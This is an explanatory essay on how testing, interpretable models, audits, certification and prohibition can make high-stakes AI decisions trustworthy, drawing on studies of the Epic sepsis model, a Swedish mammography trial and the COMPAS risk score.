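# Auditing, interpretability, certification and prohibition as ways to make high-stakes AI decisions trustworthy

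## What makes a decision high-stakes, and what trustworthy means

Hospitals, employers, lenders and courts use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets urgent care, a job interview, a loan or release on bail. These decisions are high-stakes because each can seriously affect a particular person's health, liberty, income or legal rights. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that machine learning developed around low-stakes problems such as reading handwriting and placing online advertisements, whereas even one error may be unacceptable in a high-stakes decision. People disagree about what would justify relying on AI for such decisions. Some ask for good test results, some for models that a person can follow, and others for outside audits or official certification, while some would prohibit AI in certain decisions.

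A system can influence a high-stakes decision without making it. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a guidance page on EU law, gives the example of software that flags benefit applications for possible fraud. A human case handler investigates each flagged application and decides, but the flag determines who faces the extra scrutiny and delay, so the Commission classes the software as "high-risk" under the law. Software that only summarises medical reports is not classed as high-risk, provided the case handler reviews the relevant information before deciding.

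### Relying on a sepsis alert

Sepsis is a runaway reaction to infection that damages the organs, and it is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites evidence that each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. Many hospitals therefore run software meant to detect sepsis early. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the health-records company Epic Systems, scores every patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold that the hospital chooses. Epic reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals were using the model's second version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested that version on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four US health systems.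 To compare the health systems, they set each one's threshold at the score that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

The 60% figure overstates the chance that the model would catch a patient's sepsis. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour if the patient has no blood count. At the University of Michigan, 30% of the sepsis patients met the definition of sepsis within that hour and had no blood count yet. Wong and colleagues left these patients out of the calculation. If they are included, only about 42% of the Michigan cases would have set off an alert in time.

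When an alert appears, a doctor needs to know how likely it is to be right. In the four health systems, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the same model, without local tuning, at three hospitals around Boston. Counting each hospital stay once, they found six false alerts for every true one. When they went through the same stays hour by hour and asked whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, which is closer to what a doctor on the ward experiences, they found 24 false alerts for every true one. Doctors also want alerts to come before they suspect sepsis, and here the evidence is more encouraging. Wong and colleagues found that correct alerts typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours, depending on the health system, before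 the first sign that staff suspected sepsis.

A hospital needs to know whether results from elsewhere hold for its own patients. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so an administrator who copied a neighbour's threshold could miss many more patients or overwhelm nurses with alerts. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients. They did not design their study to measure whether fewer patients die when a hospital uses the model, which is presumably what a hospital board cares about most.

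A regulator needs to know whether the system that passed its tests is still the system in use. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, gives the example of a triage system that is certified before an outbreak of respiratory disease. The provider, which makes the system, retrains it in overnight updates for about a month, adds new fairness constraints and changes how it explains its outputs. The hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy holds steady, and the provider insists that the system is the same one. Many clinicians disagree and want a full, costly re-assessment. Twelve institutions hold licences, so a lot of money and some patients' safety depend on who is right. Ferrario proposes that a system stays the same only while its function, the documented requirements for its proper working and the degree to which it meets them all stay constant.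 By that test, the triage system has become a new one, unless its documentation provided for the changes and it still meets its requirements to the same degree.

### Trusted and trustworthy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property. People trust a system when they rely on it, whether or not they should, and the system is trustworthy when it deserves that reliance. Many philosophers would object to using either word for software, because they think of trust as something the trusted party can betray, and a broken alarm clock only disappoints its owner. For software, though, it is enough to define trustworthiness as deserving reliance.

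A system can be widely trusted without being trustworthy. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version of Epic's sepsis model after its release in 2018, and several independent teams then found that it was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without. More than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025. Adoption figures are therefore weak evidence of quality. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill mocks the inference from popularity to quality by comparing it to the claim that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong. She also insists that misplaced mistrust does damage, and cites parents who refused the measles vaccine for their children.

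*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls trust in a model warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the model worse would, in principle, lower the trust. If doctors would follow a sepsis alert just as readily after it became unreliable, their trust is not warranted, even if the alert is good today. Trusting a model more than it deserves leads to misuse, and trusting it less leads to disuse. Trust based on good evidence can also turn out to be misplaced, as when a hospital trusts a model because of a careful study from another city and then finds that it fails locally. In the encyclopedia's terms, the hospital's trust was justified but not well-grounded.

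*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* also ties trustworthiness to a "contract", a specified thing the model is supposed to do. For example, Wong and colleagues found one sepsis case for every four to eight alerts over a whole hospital stay, and they suggest this could be good enough to put patients on a watchlist. For predicting sepsis within 12 hours, the ratio was one case for every 21 to 35 alerts. It may therefore be reasonable to rely on the same software for the watchlist but not for an urgent call to the bedside.

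### Black boxes and explanations

A black box is a model that turns inputs into outputs in a way people cannot follow. This can happen because the model is too complicated for anyone to understand or because its owner keeps it secret (Rudin, 2018, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*). The Epic model has been a black box for both reasons. Its first version was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors and is fairly easy to understand for anyone who has the weights, but the company kept it proprietary. The second version combines many decision trees and uses 66 features of the patient. Publishing it would help outside experts, but a nurse still could not trace how it produced a score.

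An interpretable model is designed so that a person can follow how it reaches each output. Rudin warns against an all-purpose definition, because what people can follow depends on the field. For data in tables, a model with few factors is often interpretable, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once.

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black box's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Rudin argues that such an account must be imperfect, because if it matched the black box completely, one could discard the black box and use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time misdescribes it the other 10%, and the user may have no way of telling whether a given explanation is wrong.

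### Why accuracy is more than one number

Models that sort people into two groups make two kinds of error. A false alarm is when the model flags someone it shouldn't, and a miss is when it fails to flag someone it should. Suppose that 500 people in a population of 10,000 are ill. Model A catches 90% of them and raises false alarms on 10% of the healthy people. Model B catches 85% and raises false alarms on 8%. The last column of the table shows the results of flagging nobody.

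| | Model A | Model B | Flag nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses among 500 ill people | 50 | 75 | 500 |
| False alarms among 9,500 healthy people | 950 | 760 | 0 |
| Share of all 10,000 classified correctly | 90% | 91.65% | 95% |
| Total cost if a miss costs ten times a false alarm | 1,450 | 1,510 | 5,000 |
| Total cost if a miss costs five times a false alarm | 1,200 | 1,135 | 2,500 |

(The unit of harm is one false alarm.) Flagging nobody gives the highest share of correct answers, which makes that share an absurd way to judge a system meant to find sick people. Model A has 25 fewer misses than model B but 190 more false alarms, so A is the better choice only if a miss is more than 190 ÷ 25, or 7.6, times as bad as a false alarm.

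Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, show how to get at this ratio without asking people to price a death. Ask instead how high the risk would have to be before they acted. A man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of prostate cancer, but not below it, is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, because a 20% risk means odds of one to four. Writing *p* for that threshold and *n* for the number of people, they define

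net benefit = (true positives ÷ *n*) − (false positives ÷ *n*) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

If missing an ill person is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a risk of 1 in 11. At that threshold, Model A has a net benefit of 0.0355 and Model B 0.0349, a difference equivalent to catching six more ill people per 10,000 with no added false alarms. If missing an ill person is five times as bad, the threshold is 1 in 6 and Model B has the higher net benefit, at 0.0273 compared with 0.0260 for Model A.

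Someone always chooses the ratio, even if nobody writes it down. *Analysis and implications of validation results* states the choice made for a sepsis warning model for older patients. The developers prioritized catching cases, because a missed case can mean irreversible organ damage or death, and accepted a risk of alarm fatigue. That risk complicates the arithmetic above, which assumes that every false alarm does the same harm. Once staff begin to ignore alerts, each further false alarm makes them more likely to miss cases the model has correctly flagged.

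### Five approaches and four kinds of cost

The rival answers differ in when they act and in who pays.

- **Testing by results** acts before a system goes into use and again while it runs; developers and hospitals pay for the studies, and patients bear the errors that the studies overlook.
- **Interpretable models** act at the design stage, and the cost falls mainly on developers, who may lose the income from a secret formula, though it would fall on patients too if the simpler model made more mistakes.
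- **Outside audits** examine a system against stated criteria, usually once it is in use, at the expense of the company, its customers or the public.
- **Certification** acts before sale: the provider pays for the assessment, and buyers wait for it and probably pay part of the bill.
- **Prohibition** acts before any use at all, and its cost falls on people whom the system would have helped.

Making AI decisions more trustworthy can reduce accuracy, cost money or cause delay. Lower accuracy means more misses or more false alarms, though Rudin denies that interpretable models are usually less accurate. The expense is easier to see, as with the re-assessment in Ferrario's triage case. A slow procedure may hold back a useful product or a needed safeguard. In Europe, delay has held back safeguards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline records that the technical standards for high-risk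 AI missed deadlines in April and August 2025, which was one reason lawmakers postponed the rules themselves.

The harm from not using an AI system can be large, but it is the hardest to notice because nobody can identify the patients the system would have saved. NEJM Journal Watch reports a randomised trial of a warning system that reads nurses' notes, covering 74 hospital units and about 60,000 admissions. In-hospital deaths were 0.55% in units with the system and 0.95% in the others, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, describes a fall in mortality from 23.1% to 18.6% among high-risk patients at 11 hospitals that used a different Epic alert, but the study did not use random assignment, so other changes in care could explain some of the fall. If the trial's result holds up elsewhere, a hospital with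 25,000 admissions a year would have about 100 more deaths annually without such a system.

The European Union's AI Act combines several of these approaches in one law. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four tiers. The first bans nine practices, including social scoring. The second covers high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring credit and ranking emergency patients. Providers of these systems must pass a conformity assessment (a check against the legal requirements) before sale, although most of the duties in this tier start only in December 2027 or later. The third tier requires transparency, and the law leaves everything else unregulated. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* objects that this scheme conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The objection has some force, because a regulator can reasonably accept a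 sepsis model's risks in return for its benefits while a doctor in a particular ward still has little reason to believe its alerts.

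## Judging a system by its tested results

A doctor deciding whether to believe a sepsis alert can ask how the model produced it, or how often such alerts have been right. Several philosophers think the track record is what matters, and that a good enough one justifies relying on a model even if nobody understands how it works.

### The case for relying on what works

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 for judging medical software by its tested results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Doctors also guess how a patient's age or other illnesses will change a drug's effect, often without being able to say what the guess is based on. London sees no reason to hold software to a higher standard. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) treats this as a common argument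 among those who would accept opaque systems, though he opposes it.

In medicine, too, explanations have turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning, but trials eventually showed that this was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent cancer, but researchers stopped one trial early because the people taking beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had more cancer and more deaths than the comparison group. London concludes that careful testing is a better guide than a shaky theory, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". But he wants regulators to limit each system to the tasks on which it has been tested, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions.

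In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) support this approach with reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs, whether or not the believer understands the process. They call their version for software computational reliabilism. For example, hospital staff are justified in believing that a black box has calculated the right chemotherapy dose if the system is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. A lucky streak is not enough, because a reliable system's next result is more likely to be right than that of an unreliable system that happened to start well.

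Everything then depends on showing that the system is reliable, and Durán and Jongsma list four kinds of evidence:

- checks against known solutions and against experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which asks whether a result reflects the world or only the model's own assumptions;
- the past successes and failures of similar methods;
- the judgement of experts in the field.

High accuracy alone does not make a system reliable. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) discusses a neural network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces, using about 1,850 identity photographs. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen criminal above a randomly chosen non-criminal, was 0.954, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Durán still calls the network unreliable, because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social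 conditions that a face does not show.

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations would help much. If a second algorithm explains the first, users need a reason to believe the second. This is a good argument against post-hoc explanations, but it hardly applies to a model simple enough to read directly.

Their conclusion is also limited to what doctors may believe, and leaves open what they should do. Two doctors who both put safety first may accept a reliable warning that a premature baby is at risk of sepsis and still act differently. One gives antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

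Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) questions whether there is a black box problem. She argues that "interpretable" has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination. Tracing how a network reached its output may achieve neither. In a 2021 summary of the paper, also titled *Against Interpretability*, Pedeferri compares this tracing to asking people why they gave an answer and hearing how their neurons fired. For justification, Krishnan relies on tested reliability, as Durán and Jongsma do. Investigators can look for discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups, and developers can correct many disparities without explaining the model.

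The argument these authors share runs roughly as follows:

1. What matters most about a way of making high-stakes decisions is how often, and how badly, it goes wrong.
2. People can measure how well a system performs without understanding how it works.
3. A plausible account of how something works is weak evidence that it does work, at least where the underlying science is incomplete.
4. Insisting on models that people can follow will sometimes mean accepting more errors.
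5. So if tests show that an opaque system does a particular task better than the available alternatives, people should rely on it for that task.

Buijsman compares judging a system by its tested results to the familiar view that a criminal trial procedure is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. Some critics reply that institutions owe people reasons as well as good outcomes, and Rudin denies that readable models usually make more errors. Even if both objections fail, the argument still depends on measuring performance properly, which is difficult.

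### What proof of performance requires

Developers first test a model on data they set aside before training, to see whether it has learned a pattern or only memorised examples. But these held-out cases usually come from the same hospitals and record-keeping as the training cases, so a model that exploits some local quirk will pass.

External validation tests a model on data from people and places that were not used to build it. It can rely on old records, which makes it fairly cheap, but those records cannot show what doctors would have done if they had seen the model's output.

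In a randomised trial, researchers assign people by lottery to care with or without the system, and compare what happens to the two groups. This tests the staff along with the software. Buijsman's main objection to judging AI by accuracy is that people may ignore good advice or follow bad advice, but the results of a trial include any harm this causes.

The last step is to monitor the system in use, because patients, staff and software all change after a trial ends. Few systems have been through all four steps, but an AI system for reading mammograms (breast X-rays) comes close.

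### The Swedish mammography trial

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women either to this double reading or to screening with AI support (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026). In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones.

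| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44.2%. The counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

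The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, and are often more aggressive. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant: the data fit anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Gommers and colleagues are therefore more careful than ecancer, which presents the difference as a reduction that the AI achieved. They had decided in advance to accept AI support as no worse than double reading if they could rule out a rise of more than 20%, and they narrowly did. The trial shows that a programme can cut the reading work by almost half and find more cancers at screening without a large rise in interval cancers, but it does not show that AI reduces them.

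Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer turned up in the following two years. The next screening would presumably have found some of the extra cancers, and others might never have harmed the woman. Chance may also account for part of the gap. Kristina Lång, the lead author, wants studies of later screening rounds, which should help to explain it.

The trial covered one country, one type of mammography machine and one AI system, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. The researchers did not collect information on race or ethnicity, which Krishnan's method for finding discrimination requires, so nobody can use this trial to check whether the benefit was equal across ethnic groups.

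### Watching a system in use

Evidence from routine screening supports the same conclusion. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark's national programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI, while false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. These comparisons are weaker evidence than a randomised trial because the groups may have differed in other ways, but they cover ordinary clinics and far more women.

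Driverless taxis need monitoring for the same reasons as the systems discussed here, although they do not make the same kind of high-stakes decisions. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, reports that they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo makes this comparison itself, and the result depends partly on which human drivers are used for comparison.

The choice of measure also matters. If a driverless car enters a closed construction zone and nobody is hurt, a count of injury crashes will miss it, even though the next such mistake might kill a road worker. Monitoring therefore has to cover individual incidents as well as averages, and somebody outside the company needs the power to act on them.

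### The sepsis model outside its maker's data

Hospitals adopted the first version of the Epic sepsis model before outsiders had tested it, and it later performed worse than Epic had reported. Epic built and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company's fact sheet gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 University of Michigan study of 38,455 hospital stays, found an AUC of 0.63.

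The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays that involved sepsis, or 67%, and raised alerts on 18% of all stays, according to a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). These figures mean that only about one alert in eight was right. Alerts would be most useful for sepsis patients whom doctors had missed, but the model caught such patients in only 7% of all sepsis cases.

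Much of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. Epic's own test may have been accurate, but it measured the wrong thing. One of the Michigan researchers, quoted in IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to patients. NHLBI describes Epic's definition as based on sepsis-related treatment. A model can do well on such a definition by detecting that a doctor has already started treatment, when an alert is useless. The Michigan team excluded scores recorded after doctors had intervened.

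Results also varied widely between hospitals. Tuttle and colleagues cite outside tests of the first version with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. In November 2022, Epic released a second version, which it trains on each hospital's own data using a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found that this version had AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, a large improvement despite the many false alerts. But their study appeared more than three years after the release, and hospitals had been using the model on patients since 2022.

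### What tests leave out

**Changes in the population.** A model can keep the same skill and still become less useful. Suppose it catches 60% of sepsis cases and raises a false alarm on 10% of other patients. When 7% of patients have sepsis, 31% of its alerts are right, but that drops to 18% if only 3.5% of patients have sepsis. The model's skill can also change. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters in which the first Epic model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A hospital that opens a cancer ward could therefore make its sepsis alerts less accurate without changing the software.

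Testing can miss rare failures. If a system makes no serious error in 1,000 tests, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 330 (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). Showing that serious errors happen less than once in 100,000 cases would take about 300,000 tests with no serious error. Some errors are also too strange for testers to look for. Buijsman mentions that Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway.

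Computational reliabilism has some trouble here, because a system that is right most of the time can still cause an occasional disaster. Durán accepts that the severity of errors matters as well as their number. His example is Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software thoroughly, operators could not understand its error messages, and the machine had no independent safety mechanism to stop an overdose when the software failed. That last defect suggests a partial remedy, since such a mechanism can limit the damage from a rare error even if engineers did not foresee its cause.

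A lender never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. Suppose it had 10,000 applicants and lent to 6,000, of whom 300 defaulted. A new model recommends 1,000 of the people the lender rejected. If the lender had accepted them too, its default rate could have been anywhere from 4.3% (if all 1,000 repaid) to 18.6% (if none did). The lender cannot narrow that range using its own records, however many loans they contain. Similarly, employers don't see how the candidates they rejected would have performed, and courts don't see whether the defendants they detained would have come back for trial.

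The lender could estimate the group's default rate by lending to a random 200 of the 1,000. If 10 defaulted, the true rate for the group would probably lie between about 2% and 9%. But the lender would lose money on the loans that defaulted, and a court could hardly release defendants at random. Where nobody can run such an experiment, the claim that an opaque model makes better decisions rests partly on guesswork about the people it would treat differently.

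A version of this problem arises in medicine because doctors' treatment changes the outcomes being predicted. Researchers once found that a neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This matched the records, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. The records contained no evidence of what would have happened without it. London answers that the network may be sound for predicting deaths under normal care, but that nobody had tested it for deciding who needs intensive care. That seems correct, though it relies heavily on hospitals noticing the difference between the two tasks.

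### How long a trial stays valid

The Swedish trial took four years and nine months from the first enrolment to the publication of its main result. The Swedish Cancer Society, the country's regional cancer centres and the government funded it. A trial that could settle whether AI reduces interval cancers would cost far more. These cancers are so rare that researchers would need more than half a million women in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true reduction of 12%. Saving radiologists' time might offset some of the cost, but no one is likely to run a trial of that size for most AI products.

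The software can change before a trial's results are published. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, and version 2.1 became available to clinics in December 2024, thirteen months before the trial's main result appeared. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 117,709 old examinations from Norway. The new version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, but also to 31.4% of the women whom radiologists had called back unnecessarily, up from 25.2%.

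The old version gave the highest score to 90 of 200 interval cancers and the new version gave it to 89, but these were not all the same women's cancers. The new version raised 23 to the highest score and dropped 24 others below it. Re-testing on stored images like this is much quicker than a trial and can catch an update that makes a product worse, but it cannot show how radiologists will respond to the new scores. A clinic that installs version 2.1 and still sends the highest-scoring images to two radiologists will be double-checking a somewhat different group of women from the one in the trial.

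## Using only models whose reasoning can be followed

The Norwegian re-test showed that a software update had changed which cancers got the highest score, but not why. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks people should not accept this when the stakes are high. She wants them to use models that a person can read instead of relying on a second program to explain a black box.

### Rudin's argument

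Rudin's first premise is that post-hoc explanations cannot be fully faithful, since a perfect one could replace the black box. An explanation that gives the same outputs as the black box may still compute them differently. In the US arrest data she has worked with, age and criminal record are correlated with race. A program that explains a risk score could therefore attribute a man's high score to his being black, even though the score never uses race.

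This premise supports a weaker conclusion than the one Rudin draws, because an incomplete account can still be true. An explanation that a lender's model gives great weight to missed payments may be accurate even if it leaves out other things the model does. Rudin herself suggests calling such accounts "summaries of predictions". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues more cautiously that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle but are not guaranteed to, because developers normally train a model only to predict well.

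Her second premise is that black boxes hide errors. One neural network for reading X-rays had learned to use the word "portable" in the images, which describes the equipment, not the patient. Rudin admits that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this. Secrecy also makes it hard to combine a score with other facts. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, leaves out how serious the current charge is. The judge has to account for that separately, and Rudin thinks many may not know this.

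Her third premise is that an equally accurate interpretable model usually exists, at least for data in tables whose columns mean something, such as age or number of missed payments. She argues this partly because many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. She also draws on her work predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, but reading the models helped the team find mistakes in the data. Correcting those mistakes improved the predictions significantly. Most developers still prefer post-hoc explanation because they assume that a readable model must perform worse, according to *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026).

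If Rudin is right on all three points, a black box usually adds risk and brings no benefit. She therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may use a black box if an interpretable model performs just as well. Selling one anyway could count as false advertising. She also offers a weaker rule, requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes her position as putting the burden of proof on whoever claims that the interpretable model is worse, but adds that people must test that model's accuracy rather than assume it.

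Rudin's rule leaves open what to do when the black box is better. In *Transparent AI*, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues (2025) imagine a diagnostic tool that is wrong 2% of the time and explains nothing, and a doctor who is wrong 15% of the time and can explain everything. They expect most people to hesitate to trust the tool. Choosing the doctor would mean 13 more wrong diagnoses per 100 patients, and the rule would not require that choice. Regulators would also have to define "just as well", which depends on how they weigh misses against false alarms.

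### What a 90% match can hide

Suppose a lender's black box refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants, and an explanation program describes it as approving everyone. The description is right for 90% of applicants but wrong for everyone who was refused. This example is extreme, but less crude explanations can fail in the same way on a smaller scale, with the mismatches falling mostly on the people who want an explanation. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) points out that, in general, the only way to find the mismatches is to keep testing the black box with new cases.

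An applicant can at least spot a mismatch if the explanation points to approval but the black box outputs a refusal. A mismatch is harder to spot when both give the same result for different reasons. If the explanation attributes a refusal to her debts, she may spend a year paying them off and then be refused again, because the black box's output depended on something else.

Explanations of image classifications can also be too vague to help. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that influenced a neural network's output. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog for which the maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

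A dispute about COMPAS shows how a simple stand-in for a secret model can mislead. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that being black raised a defendant's score even after allowing for criminal history and sex. Its model assumed that each extra year of age changed the score by the same amount. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, found evidence that the score falls steeply with age until about 33 and more gently after that. A model that gets age wrong can attribute an effect of age to race, so ProPublica's conclusion does not follow. But because the COMPAS formula is secret, Rudin and colleagues could not prove that race has no effect on the score.

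The company's own guide printed a formula in which age has a straight-line effect. When challenged, the company called the formula an informal description. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) objected in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that it was an equation.

### Three kinds of interpretable model

**Points-based scores.** Doctors have long used scores that they can add up by hand. This invented table does the same for a loan:

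| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past year | +2 |
| Debts above 40% of income | +1 |
| Credit history shorter than two years | +1 |
| Same job for at least three years | −1 |

| Total points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of default | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% |

Ana missed a payment last spring (2 points), owes 45% of her income (1 point), has borrowed for ten years (0 points) and has had the same job for five (−1 point). Her total is 2 points, and each point multiplies the odds of default by about 2.7. Her estimated risk is 26.9%, and the lender refuses anyone above 20%. She can see that reducing her debts to 40% of her income would lower the estimate to 11.9% and get her the loan. If the missed payment was the bank's mistake, her estimated risk should be 4.7%, and she knows which record to dispute.

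A computer can choose the factors and points from past cases. RiskSLIM, an algorithm that Rudin describes, looks for the whole numbers between −10 and 10 that minimise

average error on past cases + λ × size of the model,

where the size is the number of factors with points, and λ (lambda) sets how much accuracy the designer would give up to drop one factor. One of Rudin's collaborators had spent months trying to build such a score by hand.

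**Rule lists and sparse trees.** CORELS, another algorithm, minimises the same kind of sum for lists of if-then rules, with the number of rules as the size. If λ is 0.01, it adds a rule only if that rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. From the Broward County data, it produced the list that Rudin compares with COMPAS:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years.
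2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The reader stops at the first rule that fits. A man of 22 with two prior offences fits the second rule, while a man of 24 with the same record fits none of the first three, so the list predicts no arrest. Such sharp age cutoffs are a weakness, because a birthday can change the prediction when little else about the person has changed. A sparse decision tree works similarly, except that either answer to a question can lead to further questions.

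**Additive models.** An additive model avoids sharp edges by giving each feature its own curve and adding up the results. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, the formula is

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₖ(*x*ₖ).

Here β₀ is a starting value, each *x* is a feature such as age, and each *f* is a curve that can be plotted and inspected. If all the curves are straight lines, the model is ordinary logistic regression. The explainable boosting machine learns more flexible curves by combining many small decision trees. It can also include a few terms that depend on two features at once, each of which can be shown as a heat map.

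In one such model of pneumonia deaths, the age curve rises from −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those aged 85 and over. That difference of 0.6 multiplies the odds of death by about 1.8, if everything else stays the same. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, warns that sudden jumps in a curve at round numbers almost always come from human, social or policy effects.

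### COMPAS and a wrong answer on a form

COMPAS comes from Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. A questionnaire collects 137 pieces of information, some from the person and some from an evaluator, and software converts the relevant ones into scores from 1 to 10. COMPAS is still in use. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026) assessed its accuracy for a jail in New Mexico.

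Rudin reports that the three-rule list and COMPAS have similar rates of false positives and false negatives on the Broward County data. The list is free, and a judge could memorise it. Rudin and colleagues do not recommend using it, but they value it because people can see what it does and criticise it. They can see, for instance, that it treats men of 18 to 20 more harshly than women of the same age. Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin man who received a six-year sentence after COMPAS rated him high-risk, objected that the score counted his sex against him, but the company would not reveal how the score weighs sex.

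equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* objected to a similar comparison in 2018, which involved a rival with only two questions. The company suspected that the researchers had developed and tested the rival on the same data, which makes a model look better than it is. It also took the equal accuracy as confirmation that COMPAS works. The first objection is a fair demand for external validation, and a court outside Florida would have to test the three-rule list on its own defendants too. The second may be true, but it gives a court no reason to pay for a secret score when a free one does as well.

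Rudin also argues that long questionnaires make errors more likely. If people enter 1% of answers wrongly, a form with 130 answers has a 73% chance of containing at least one error. But equivant replies that most of the questions concern a person's needs and that the risk score has only six inputs. Rudin and colleagues later wrote that the violence score uses up to 26 questionnaire items, so the company presumably counts groups of items as single inputs. The chance of at least one error is 23% with 26 items and 3% with the three facts in the rule list. The shorter list is still less prone to error, but the difference is smaller than Rudin suggested.

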